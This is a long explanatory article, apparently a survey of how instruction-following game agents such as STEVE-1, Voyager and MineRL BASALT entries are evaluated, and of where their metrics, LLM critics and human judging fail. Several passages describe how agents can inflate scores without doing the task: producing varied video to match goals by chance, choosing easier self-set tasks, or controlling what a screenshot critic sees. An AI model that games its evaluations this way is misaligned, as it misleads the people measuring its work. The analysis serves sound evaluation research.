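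MineDojo's average reward penalised an agent that wandered before digging a good hole. The minimum distance to the goal video doesn't, because it depends only on the agent's closest moment. But that moment lasts only 0.8 seconds, so an agent that slips into a pond, briefly reaches a distance of 0.03 and climbs straight out scores better than one that stays underwater for a minute at 0.04.

The minimum also favours agents that produce varied video. An episode of 3,000 steps contains 2,985 windows, so an agent that spins and jumps has many chances to match a goal by accident. Longer episodes give it more chances, as with the Playhouse success detector, which passed an episode if any clip looked successful. What the agent does outside the best-matching window doesn't affect the score.

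### MineCLIP as goal and measure

The bigger difficulty is that almost every stage used MineCLIP. It provided the goals during training and most of the examples for the text model. For the tests with video goals, the researchers used it to search a tenth of their gameplay data for clips matching each instruction, then chose by hand one that clearly showed the task being done. The agent received that clip's embedding as its goal, and its score was the distance from the same embedding.

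The score therefore measures how well the agent achieved the goal as MineCLIP represents it. If MineCLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to two events that a person would distinguish, the agent's goal doesn't specify which one the person wants, and the score won't reflect the mistake if the agent does the wrong one.

The researchers also found that when a goal clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. It was matching the clip too literally, which would have scored excellently on the distance measure. Many of the automatically matched clips had this fault, so the researchers took each embedding from eight frames later, when the block was more likely to break. Choosing the test-goal clips by hand was a sensible safeguard, but it only ensures that each clip shows the right event, and the embedding may still miss what matters about that event.

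### Comparing every goal with every other goal's episodes

The best answer to the circularity objection is a comparison across all 11 simple tasks. The researchers measured the distance from each goal to the episodes recorded under every prompt, giving an 11-by-11 grid. If the agent ignored its goals, the episodes recorded for "go swimming" would be no closer to the swimming clip than any others, and only about one goal in 11 would be closest to its own episodes by chance.

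Nine of the 11 video goals were closest to their own episodes. The exceptions were digging, which the agent confused with getting dirt, and going underwater, which it confused with swimming. Both confusions are mild, since digging a hole, for example, usually produces dirt.

This comparison removes some of MineCLIP's biases. If MineCLIP gives low distances to any video with a lot of grass, the distances fall for every prompt's episodes, without favouring the right prompt. But if an agent has learned to produce video that MineCLIP gives a low distance to a broken flower when no flower was broken, it will do so mainly when a flower is the goal, and the grid will show a match. The grid therefore shows that goals steer the agent, but not that the agent achieves them.

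Lifshitz and colleagues checked the second claim by watching the same videos and judging whether the agent had done each task. The table compares their results with MineCLIP's.

| Task | Success when it was the goal | Highest success under another goal | Closest to its own episodes by MineCLIP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig a hole | 100% | 100% (dirt, seeds) | No |
| Get dirt | 100% | 90% (digging, seeds) | Yes |
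| Look at the sky | 100% | 80% (leaves) | Yes |
| Break leaves | 70% | 90% (wood) | Yes |
| Break wood | 100% | 40% (leaves) | Yes |
| Collect seeds | 50% | 30% (flower) | Yes |
| Break a flower | 20% | 10% (wood, seeds, swimming) | Yes |
| Explore | 100% | 100% (swimming) | Yes |
| Swim | 80% | 90% (exploring) | Yes |
| Go underwater | 40% | 50% (swimming) | No |
| Open the inventory | 100% | 100% (sky) | Yes |

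STEVE-1 includes this table to verify that MineCLIP's scores correspond well to human judgment. They broadly do, since most tasks succeeded most often under their own goals, but the two measures disagree on most of the exceptions. People found three tasks that succeeded more often under a different goal (leaves, swimming and going underwater), and MineCLIP flagged only the last of these. It also flagged digging, even though the agent never failed at that task.

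The flower goal is the clearest case of episodes matching the goal video without the agent succeeding. The flower video was closest to the episodes in which a flower was the goal, but the agent broke a flower in only two of those ten episodes. Perhaps it walked up to flowers and looked at them, or swung at them and missed.

The verdicts also show behaviour that would not worsen either score. When the goal was to look at the sky, the agent opened its inventory in all ten episodes. A person watching would wonder why, but a brief view of the sky is enough for a low distance.

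With only ten episodes per goal, the success rates are imprecise. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the difference between 40% and 50% for going underwater is one episode. The researchers also judged their own agent and warned that their verdicts were subjective.

### What "12 of 13 tasks" counts

According to the paper's abstract, STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of the 13 are in the table. The other two are building a tower and making wooden planks, which the agent almost never managed when given only the final goal. When the researchers did the planning by splitting each task into 1,500 steps of gathering dirt or logs and then 1,500 steps of building or crafting, the agent built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the time.

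Lifshitz and colleagues don't name the thirteenth task or say how often the agent must succeed for a task to count. Breaking a flower is probably the one left out, since they describe it as less reliable than the others. The success rates for video goals show how much the total depends on that threshold.

| Success rate required | Tasks passed out of 13 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 12 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 70% | 9 |
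| 80% | 7 |
| 100% | 6 |

Reaching 12 requires a pass mark of 40% or lower, which is low for the word "robustly". Results with text may well be worse, because the agent often did better with video goals than with text goals.

### Punching the wrong animal

Overgeneralising was one of the agent's most common mistakes. For example, if the goal is a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that. This can be useful when no cows are around, but it is a failure when a cow is a few steps further away. More training reduced the problem. Given the goal of looking up and punching a tree, an agent trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while one with more training walked to a tree first.

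Lifshitz and colleagues think the tendency to generalise probably comes from the MineCLIP embeddings. If so, the distance measure may be particularly bad at detecting this mistake, because the agent and the measure both use those embeddings, and a punched pig would be close to a punched cow in that space. Their grid couldn't show this, since none of its 11 tasks involved animals. Adding one goal for cows and another for pigs, with both animals nearby, would test it directly.

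Other researchers have found distinctions that the embeddings seem to lose. *GROOT* (2023), which introduced an agent that takes its instructions as videos, tested STEVE-1 with clips of a player digging down and then mining horizontally, a good way to find diamonds. STEVE-1 dug down easily but didn't keep mining horizontally, and it found no diamonds in 25 ten-minute runs. *GROOT* attributes this to STEVE-1's goal space failing to encode details such as the direction of mining.

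Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Optimus-2*, plotted MineCLIP's features for video of four tasks (gathering logs, seeds, dirt and stone) and found the tasks thoroughly mixed. This is weaker evidence against the minimum distance measure than it seems, because the plot reduces many dimensions to two. Much of any episode is also walking, which looks the same whatever the goal, while the minimum distance uses only the most distinctive moment.

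The STEVE-1 paper calls evaluating such agents an open research problem, because measured capability depends on the starting conditions, the wording of prompts and the testers' ability to think of varied and difficult tasks. For example, the paper lists starting conditions under which STEVE-1 can achieve certain tasks. It can make a wooden pickaxe if it already has the materials and is looking at a crafting table, and it can hit a cow if it is close to the cow and facing it.

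### Later comparisons with STEVE-1

Later projects kept the item counts. *MineDreamer* (2024) reused the early-game tasks, the maximum counts and the travel distance. Li and colleagues reported that STEVE-1 collected 10.0 blocks of dirt on average and their own agent 26.7, but STEVE-1 had also reached 26.7 two years earlier with its longer prompt. Test conditions may have differed, but wording alone could produce a lead of that size. Their agent's lead in stone, 25.7 to 3.2, is harder to explain this way.

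STEVE-1 has done much worse on broader tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, ran it on more than 800 tasks that they had designed and checked by hand. Its success rate was 8.0% on tasks that involved moving about and handling objects in the world, 3.2% on those that used menus and 3.9% on those that involved combat, compared with 30% to 33% for their own agent. They attribute the drop from STEVE-1's original results to the narrow set of tasks used to train and test earlier agents.

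STEVE-1's score as a baseline also varies between papers. Its success rate on tasks involving wooden items was 45% in *Optimus-3* (2025) and 26% in *MineEvolve* (2026), which used a different set of tasks. *VistaWise* (2025) copied STEVE-1's scores from another paper rather than rerunning the model.

Many later systems use STEVE-1 to carry out short steps chosen by a language model. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the success rate on wooden items was 41% when GPT-4V planned the steps without further help and 98% when Optimus-1, a more elaborate planner, did. STEVE-1 carried out the steps in both cases, so success on a long task reflects the planner as much as how well STEVE-1 follows instructions.

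## Voyager: exploration counts and a language model that checks its own tasks

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to choose tasks, write the programs that carry them out and decide whether they worked, with a different prompt for each job. The version of GPT-4 it used couldn't take images, so Voyager receives the game's state as text, including the agent's inventory, nearby block types, health and hunger. It acts through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library in which a few lines of code can send a character to a tree to cut it down.

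The researchers gave Voyager only a broad goal, "discover as many diverse things as possible", and let GPT-4 choose the individual tasks. GPT-4's verdict on each task determines which programs Voyager keeps. For the published evaluation, the researchers instead counted items, tools and distance travelled, and tested Voyager on four crafting tasks they chose themselves.

### One task through the loop

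Voyager uses a GPT-4 instance, which the paper calls the critic, to check its tasks. The critic's prompt includes the example "Craft a wooden pickaxe". After GPT-4 proposes a task like this, another instance writes a program for it and can reuse the five most relevant programs from earlier tasks. Running the program produces any error messages and a log with lines such as "I cannot make stone_shovel because I need: 2 more stick".

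The critic then receives the task and the current game state. In the example, the inventory contains a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The critic marks the attempt as a failure and advises crafting the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. This advice goes into the prompt for the next version of the program, along with the old code, the log and any errors.

If the critic passes the new attempt, Voyager stores the program in its skill library and GPT-4 proposes another task. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to a list of failures and moves on, though GPT-4 can propose it again later.

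The prompt for choosing tasks tells GPT-4 to avoid any that the critic couldn't verify from the player's status. It gives "Placing 4 torches" as a bad example and rules out building, planting and trading. Voyager therefore mostly attempts tasks that are easy to check, and the critic's pass rate doesn't measure how well Voyager would do on the rest.

### Errors in the critic's verdicts

The critic receives the state after the program has run, but not the state before. According to its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory means that the agent has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar means that it has eaten. But the flesh may have come from an earlier zombie, and an agent that was never hungry also has a full bar.

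*Odyssey* (2024), which describes a later Minecraft agent, also gives its critic the inventory from before the task, which would show that the agent already had the flesh. For crafting tasks, however, the prompt's only criterion is still whether the item is in the current inventory or equipment, so an agent asked to craft a pickaxe could pass with one it already had.

Vague tasks cause a different problem. In another example from Voyager's prompt, the task is to deposit "useless items" in a chest, and the critic fails the agent for still having 28 occupied inventory slots when the limit is 20, though the task doesn't mention a limit. An agent could meet that limit by depositing useful items such as its iron pickaxe and keeping its granite.

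Wang and colleagues mention a false fail, in which the critic didn't count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. GPT-4 also proposed some impossible tasks, such as crafting a "copper sword", which didn't exist in the game. The critic is correct to fail the agent on those tasks, but such failures don't measure the agent's ability.

If the critic wrongly fails a task, Voyager wastes rounds and may discard a working program. A false pass adds a faulty program to the library, where later programs can build on it. Allowing four rounds makes false passes more likely. If the critic wrongly passed 10% of failures, independently each time, a task that the agent never completed would still pass 34% of the time. Wang and colleagues reported that Voyager retrieves relevant skills within the top five 96.5% of the time, but published no error rate for the critic.

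Language models have done badly in other tests of checking their own work. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model checking block-stacking plans accepted 54 of 55 valid plans but also 38 of 45 invalid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 57%. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the model instead rejected many correct answers in two kinds of problem. Voyager's critic has an easier task because it reads what happened after the program ran, while those models had to judge untested answers.

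Removing the critic reduced the number of different items Voyager found by 73%, more than removing any other source of feedback. But without the critic, Voyager spent all four rounds on every task, even when the first program worked, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in a full run of 160 rounds. Wasted rounds therefore probably explain some of the drop, and the result is better evidence that Voyager needs a signal to stop than that the critic's verdicts are accurate. Replacing the critic with a scripted inventory check would have helped to separate these two explanations.

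### Items, tools and distance

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three designs for language-model agents. They adapted these three to Minecraft and told them to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". They ran each design three times. The table gives the number of different items the paper lists for each run.

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
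|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 | 63 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 | 19 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Three runs is a small sample, but Voyager's worst run found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best. Reflexion used Voyager's critic and still found only five items per run, so self-checking alone can't explain Voyager's lead. AutoGPT had no critic and treated a step as done if its code ran without an error, even if the code failed to make the shovel.

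The item count is a reasonable score for the broad goal, but it doesn't show whether Voyager did the tasks it set itself. If GPT-4 proposed crafting a shield and the program collected wool instead, the count would still rise. A diamond sword counts the same as dirt, and oak and acacia planks count as two items, so reaching a different forest helps raise the count. Dying is only a small setback, because the agent keeps its inventory, whereas a player in the ordinary game would drop everything.

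The researchers also recorded how many rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material. ReAct and Reflexion never made one.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager reached the diamond level in one of three runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. This is too little evidence to establish that the skill library helped, even though the version without it never reached that level.

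AutoGPT's figures are also odd. The paper reports that it made iron tools in all three runs, within a limit of 160 rounds, but the item list for its first run contains no tools. The reported time to reach iron tools is 135 ± 103 rounds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, this is impossible for three runs within the limit, whose standard deviation could be at most about 43. At least one run probably exceeded the limit. Voyager is clearly faster, but the headline claim that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster depends on an average that one slow run could have raised considerably.

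The researchers measured distance by drawing the smallest circle around the positions where each agent had called GPT-4, and reported that Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the baselines. As with STEVE-1's travel distance, an agent can do well on this measure by running in a straight line.

### Four tasks that the researchers chose

Only one experiment tested whether Voyager could carry out a given instruction. The researchers emptied its inventory, put it in a new world and asked it for one of four items it had not been asked to make before. GPT-4 split each task into steps, and Voyager had 50 rounds to finish. The table shows successes out of three attempts, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

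| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| AutoGPT, Reflexion or ReAct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library mainly saved time, although it also raised AutoGPT's successes from zero to four.

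Exploration scores can greatly understate what an agent can do on request. Without its library, Voyager never made a diamond tool in three exploration runs of 160 rounds each, but when asked for a diamond pickaxe, it made one within 50 rounds in two of three attempts. While exploring, it may have spent its time on fish, wool and armour instead. The exploration runs therefore measured which tasks GPT-4 chose as well as what Voyager could make.

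All four tasks ask for a single item, such as a compass, so success is hard to dispute. A scripted check requires no judgement about what "near" means or whether cyan counts as blue. Scripted checks have a similar advantage in desktop software. On 120 computer tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), scripted checks of the software's state matched human verdicts on 113, while a language-model judge matched them on 95. The judge could miss small errors, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

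An inventory can't show whether the agent has built a house, though. It shows that the planks are gone, and Voyager's list of nearby blocks shows that there are planks around, but both would look the same if the agent had piled the planks in a heap, because the list gives block types without positions.

Structures can also be graded without images. *MineCEraft* (2026) tests language-model agents on construction by recovering each structure from a log of the blocks they placed and removed, then grading it with rules. This works for "a wall four blocks high and four blocks long", but a request for a cosy house would still need someone to decide what makes a house cosy.

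Wang and colleagues showed that Voyager could build a house and a Nether portal with human help. In one arrangement, a person took over the critic's job, looking at the structure and describing what was wrong with it. In another, a person replaced the task-proposing model and split the building into smaller steps. These demonstrations don't show how often Voyager would succeed, and some of the credit belongs to the person helping.

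### Adding screenshots

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave a screenshot to all three parts of the system. In a new prompt, they told the critic to judge building tasks mainly from the screenshot. They also removed the ban on building and told the agent to collect dirt for scaffolding.

The camera shows what the agent is facing, so the agent controls what the critic sees. The agent is prompted to stand at least four blocks from the finished structure, climb a dirt pole two blocks high and look at what it built. The critic fails any attempt in which it can't see a structure, even if the agent built one but looked the wrong way. Smyth and Suglia report that the agent sometimes chose a poor position.

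They tested five structures ten times each, half in flat worlds and half in ordinary ones with hills and rivers. They also checked the critic's verdicts by hand.

| Structure | Passes in flat worlds | Passes in ordinary worlds | Total passes | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 blocks high | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 7 |
| Wall, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| Stairs, 3 blocks high | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 6 |
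| Nether portal | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Three-tier pyramid | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 2 |
| All structures | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 20 of 50 | 18 |

The overall success rate was 36% by hand, close to the critic's 40%. But both false passes were pyramids, so half of the critic's pyramid passes were wrong. A pole is easy to check in a single picture, whereas a pyramid can hide a missing block on its far side. The critic's accuracy on these five structures therefore probably overstates how well it would judge a house. Smyth and Suglia discuss only false passes, so it's unclear whether they looked as carefully for good structures that the critic failed.

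The prompt's wording may have mattered too. The agent did better on stairs than on the apparently simpler wall, perhaps because the prompt described the stairs as three adjacent pillars of different heights but included no such explanation for the wall.

Smyth and Suglia describe the original Voyager as incapable of building, but its prompt had instructed GPT-4 not to propose building tasks. To find out how much the screenshots contributed, they would have needed to test the new building prompts without them. They did make that comparison for gathering resources, where screenshots made little difference. GPT-4o reached an iron pickaxe in two of three runs with or without them.

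In a final experiment, the agent chose what to build. Over 12 runs of 50 rounds, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run and succeeded in 39% of its building tasks. Success rates are hard to compare between agents here, because an agent could raise its rate by proposing easier structures, such as poles instead of pyramids. The agent succeeded more often in ordinary worlds (45%) than in flat ones (33%), the reverse of the result with fixed structures. It may have chosen easier projects on rough ground, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were only six runs in each type of world.

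## MineRL BASALT: human comparisons of pairs of videos

Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 to avoid tasks that the critic couldn't verify. The organisers of MineRL BASALT, a Minecraft competition that ran in 2021 and 2022, deliberately chose such tasks. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) planned to describe four tasks in English, provide no reward function, and have people judge the results.

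BASALT's organizers wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, and thought many existing tests made the goal too easy to infer without it. In many Atari games, for example, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so an agent driven only by curiosity can score well without receiving a reward. In Minecraft, an agent can't tell from the landscape that somebody wants a waterfall there.

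The table summarises the 2022 competition's tasks as described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | What the description asks for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode at a scenic view of it, which counts as taking a picture | 5 minutes |
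| Animal pen | Next to a village house, build a pen with a gate and at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| Village house | Build a house in the village's style and in an appropriate place, without harming the village, then give a tour | 12 minutes |

A script with access to the game's state could count the animals in a pen, but it would be hard to write one that judges whether something is "beautiful" or "in the style of the village". In an online discussion of *BASALT* at its launch, an organiser described the tasks as a test of a common claim in AI safety, that reward functions are hard to specify. If the claim is true, it should be possible to find tasks where people fail to write a good reward function even when the rules let them try.

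Each team submitted a separate agent for each task. The task descriptions were for the developers and judges, and the agents never had to read them. BASALT therefore measures how well a team can build an agent for a request the team knows in advance. This is easier than building one agent that can tell from a description whether to find a cave or build an animal pen.

### From two videos to a rating

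In 2022, the organisers recorded every agent in the same set of worlds. A judge then saw the task description and two videos that began in the same world. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the form the judges filled in. It starts with direct questions about each video, such as "Did this player create a waterfall?", then moves to comparisons, such as which player chose the better location and which seemed more human-like. Finally, the judge picks the better player overall or declares a draw, and justifies the choice in at least 100 characters.

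The overall choices feed into TrueSkill, a rating system developed at Microsoft to match players in online games (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, *TrueSkill*). It stores a mean μ (the best estimate of the player's skill) and a standard deviation σ (the uncertainty of that estimate) for each player. In the model, a player's performance varies from match to match around their skill, with a standard deviation β. The better performance wins, unless the two are close enough to count as a draw.

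New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. Suppose a judge prefers new agent A to new agent B. Ignoring the possibility of draws, the update first combines all the sources of uncertainty:

c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) = √(34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4) = 13.2.

The winner's mean then rises by (σ_A² ÷ c) × v, and the loser's falls by the same formula with σ_B. The factor v is larger for more surprising results. It equals φ(t)/Φ(t), where t is the winner's mean minus the loser's, divided by c, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For two equal agents, v is 0.80, so each mean changes by 69.4 ÷ 13.2 × 0.80 = 4.2. A's mean rises to 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink to about 7.2. Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill* package, which allows for draws, gives means of 29.4 and 20.6.

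Later matches usually change the ratings less. Suppose A has reached 30 and B 20, each with an uncertainty of 2. Another win for A would raise its mean by less than 0.1, but a loss would lower it by 1.2.

If the first match had been a draw, both means would have stayed at 25, but the uncertainties would have fallen to 6.5. This is a larger drop than after a win, because a draw implies that the two agents are close, while a win is compatible with a lead of any size.

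### Combining the four tasks

Ratings can spread out much more on one task than on another, so the organisers rescaled them before adding them up. For an agent with mean x on a task, the score is

(x − m) ÷ max(s, 1),

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of all the agents' means on that task. The final score is the sum over the four tasks, or equivalently their average.

The 2021 proposal divided by s alone. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they set a minimum of 1 for the divisor because tiny differences would otherwise count heavily on any task where all the agents behaved alike. On the village house task, for example, all the 2021 entries scored between −0.12 and 0.18, a range of 0.3, while the uncertainty of a single rating was typically about 0.7. Without the minimum,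 the top score of 0.18 would have become about 2.

This choice put a team called KAIROS first with an average of 0.67, ahead of obsidian (0.61) and NotYourRL (0.55). KAIROS scored 2.81 on waterfalls but was below average on caves and houses. Applying the proposal's original rule to the published scores puts obsidian first and KAIROS fourth. The minimum is sensible because the house scores were mostly noise, but a first place that depends on it is weak evidence that KAIROS had the best agents. The organisers acknowledged that a second round of judging might have reordered the top three.

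### The 2022 results

For the 2022 competition, the organisers hired judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After removing 417 poor answers, they had 3,049 valid ones from 65 workers. The judges also compared the teams' agents with two expert human players, the organisers' baseline agent, which was trained by behavioural cloning, and an agent that acted at random.

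| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite (third) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
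| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The ranking is plausible at both ends, since the humans are well ahead on every task and the random agent is last. GoUp's lead over the other teams is much larger than KAIROS's was a year earlier.

### A preferred attempt can still be a failure

When judges compare videos, the organisers don't have to define success. A BASALT judge only has to decide which of two houses is better, whereas pass-or-fail marking, as in the Standardised Test Suite, requires somebody to decide whether a crooked house with no door counts as a house. Comparison is especially useful when agents are weak, because most of them would score zero under pass-or-fail marking and there would be no way to rank them.

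A high rating doesn't mean that the agent did what the description asked, because an agent can rise in the rankings by failing less badly than the others. *BEDD* quotes a judge who wrote that one player couldn't climb the mountain, while the other "didn't finish the tasks" but could at least find its way around.

GoUp's average normalised score is 55% of the way from the random agent to the better human, which doesn't mean that it succeeded 55% of the time. The scores also depend on who else took part, since adding one very strong agent would lower everyone else's. Shah and colleagues accept that the scores have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, and that they can't easily be compared from one year to another.

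The judges' answers to direct questions supply some of the information missing from the rating. *BEDD* reports that GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' but did worse on everything else the judges considered, including the choice of location and the picture. The rating alone would not have shown that the agent could build waterfalls, but if the judges had only been asked about that, the agent would have looked almost human.

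The direct questions also need careful interpretation. The random agent did poorly on most of them, as expected, but the authors did not expect this for the question about harming the village. An agent that wanders without building anything is unlikely to damage a farm.

### Draws and careless judges

In 2022, judges declared a draw in 28% of cave comparisons, 31% of waterfall comparisons, and 44% of both pen and house comparisons. A draw can mean that both players built a good pen or that neither did, and TrueSkill treats the two cases identically. The organisers collected extra answers on pens and houses to compensate for the draws.

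Milani and colleagues put the draw rate in 2021 at 80%. They see the later fall in draws as a sign that the newer setup works, but note that they had also switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk. The agents had also improved, and a judge who must justify each answer may feel that a draw looks lazy. The software also affected the draw rate by choosing the pairs that would reduce uncertainty the most. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the most informative matches are those with the least predictable results. Such close matches produce more draws than random pairings would.

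To qualify, workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%. They also had to score at least 65% on a Minecraft quiz, which asked, for example, which creatures can hurt a player. The organisers then read the written justifications and discarded workers who pasted the same text repeatedly or wrote something irrelevant. This removed 12% of all answers, and the organisers found it very helpful.

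Any careless answers that remained probably had little effect on the ranking. If 10% of answers were coin flips, an agent that careful judges preferred 80% of the time would still win 77% of its matches. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. Workers took just over six minutes on average to compare two house videos and write their justification, although a single attempt could last 12 minutes. Many may have skipped through the videos. They would have seen the finished house but could easily have missed the agent breaking a villager's fence earlier.

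When they discussed rater bias in their proposal, the organisers accepted that judges might overlook something important. They didn't consider this a major problem for a competition, because the teams' job was to satisfy the judges and not the organisers. They added that in a real application it would matter whether the judgments matched real-world value. This is a fair defence of the contest, but the match also matters to anyone using the scores to find out whether agents do what people intend.

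### Does human-like movement win votes?

None of the descriptions requires the agent to move like a person, but judges seem to notice when it doesn't. One judge in *BEDD* complained in a justification that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The form may encourage this, since the question about human-likeness comes immediately before the overall verdict.

The best evidence comes from the KAIROS team's own study, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). Seven people made 268 comparisons between recorded humans and three kinds of agent. For each pair, they judged who did the task best, who was fastest and who was most human-like. The study calculated separate TrueSkill ratings for each question.

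The "best" and "most human-like" ratings put the four players in the same order on three of the four tasks. On the cave task, only two agents switched places, and their "best" ratings were 0.03 apart. Speed ratings followed the "best" ratings less closely. On the waterfall task, judges rated the human players far slower than KAIROS's main agent (18.9 against 28.9), but only slightly worse at the task (24.4 against 26.5, a gap about as large as its uncertainty).

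Human-like movement may have made judges think an attempt was better, or judges may have assumed that whoever built the better waterfall was human. On the waterfall task, they rated KAIROS's agent slightly more human-like than the humans. The agent trained purely to imitate people came last for human-likeness on every task. Goecks and colleagues think this is because it couldn't get out of water and past other obstacles, so looking human seems to depend partly on competence.

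A future evaluation could separate the two effects by asking half the judges for the overall verdict first. If the existing answers show that judges favoured the more human-like of two players who both built a waterfall, or both failed to, that would also suggest that style influenced their verdicts.

### Hand-written solutions

The winning entries in both years relied heavily on code that the teams wrote for the four tasks. KAIROS labelled 81,888 images to train a classifier to recognise things like caves, animals and open ground. A hand-written program then used the classifier's output to choose the agent's next action. For example, once the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave, a script ended the episode. To build a house, the agent repeated a sequence of actions taken from human players. GoUp combined trained detectors with scripts for pillars, walls and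 doors.

A commenter in the launch discussion had expected something like this, arguing that the tasks were simple enough for hand-written rewards and rules to work, even though such methods wouldn't scale to harder ones. They thought the contest would be more interesting if designers didn't know the task in advance. The organiser replied that real-world developers do know their task, so banning the methods they use would be unrealistic. He worried more about hand-written rules than hand-written rewards, but predicted that rules wouldn't be enough without a lot of effort.

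Both were partly right. The winners did need trained classifiers to interpret the screen, partly because the rules barred them from reading the game's internal state, and even GoUp was far behind the human players. But the commenter's main worry was justified. A script that lays the walls of a village house doesn't help an agent build a bridge, so a high BASALT score is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a new request.

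Milani and colleagues discuss this tension between a competition's purpose and its scores. Strict rules about methods would have needed constant policing, so they allowed any method and gave separate prizes for research. KABasalt, a team that tried to learn a reward model from human preferences, received two of the five votes for these prizes. Its average score was −0.38, slightly below the cloning baseline.

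### What BEDD makes reusable

The BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD) contains the 2022 judgments and material for training new agents. The training part has 361 hours of video of people doing the four tasks, with the key presses and mouse movements for every frame. The evaluation part has the 3,049 comparisons, including the answers to every question, and the videos of 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans, who also co-wrote the paper. The release also includes the code for the judging website and the seeds used to generate the test worlds.

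A researcher with a new agent can therefore record it in the same worlds and pay people to compare it with the saved videos, without repeating the old comparisons. This is still fairly expensive. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per comparison, and each player took part in about 90 comparisons per task. Testing one new agent as thoroughly would cost about $1,750.

Combining old and new judgments assumes that the old and new judges have similar standards. The saved opponents will also become less useful as agents improve. If a new agent beats all the 2022 programs almost every time, further matches against them add very little information, and only comparisons with the two human players can show how good it is. Developers could also tune an agent to the test worlds, deliberately or not, because the worlds are public.

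People have continued to compare Minecraft videos outside the competition. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used experts' choices to check automatic judges. The BEDD paper had suggested a similar use for its data, with automatic judges giving developers quick feedback and people still making the final evaluation.

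## SIMA: on-screen text, game state and expert raters across many games

The BASALT organisers could record every agent in the same set of Minecraft worlds. DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), announced in March 2024, had to follow instructions in many games, and the researchers could not inspect most of them or restart them exactly.

Like a human player, SIMA sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it mostly by behavioural cloning and focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete, such as "go to your ship" or "collect carbon". Its worlds were research environments, such as the Playhouse, and commercial games, including No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets and gather resources, and Valheim, a survival game inspired by Norse mythology.

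### Why commercial games are hard to score

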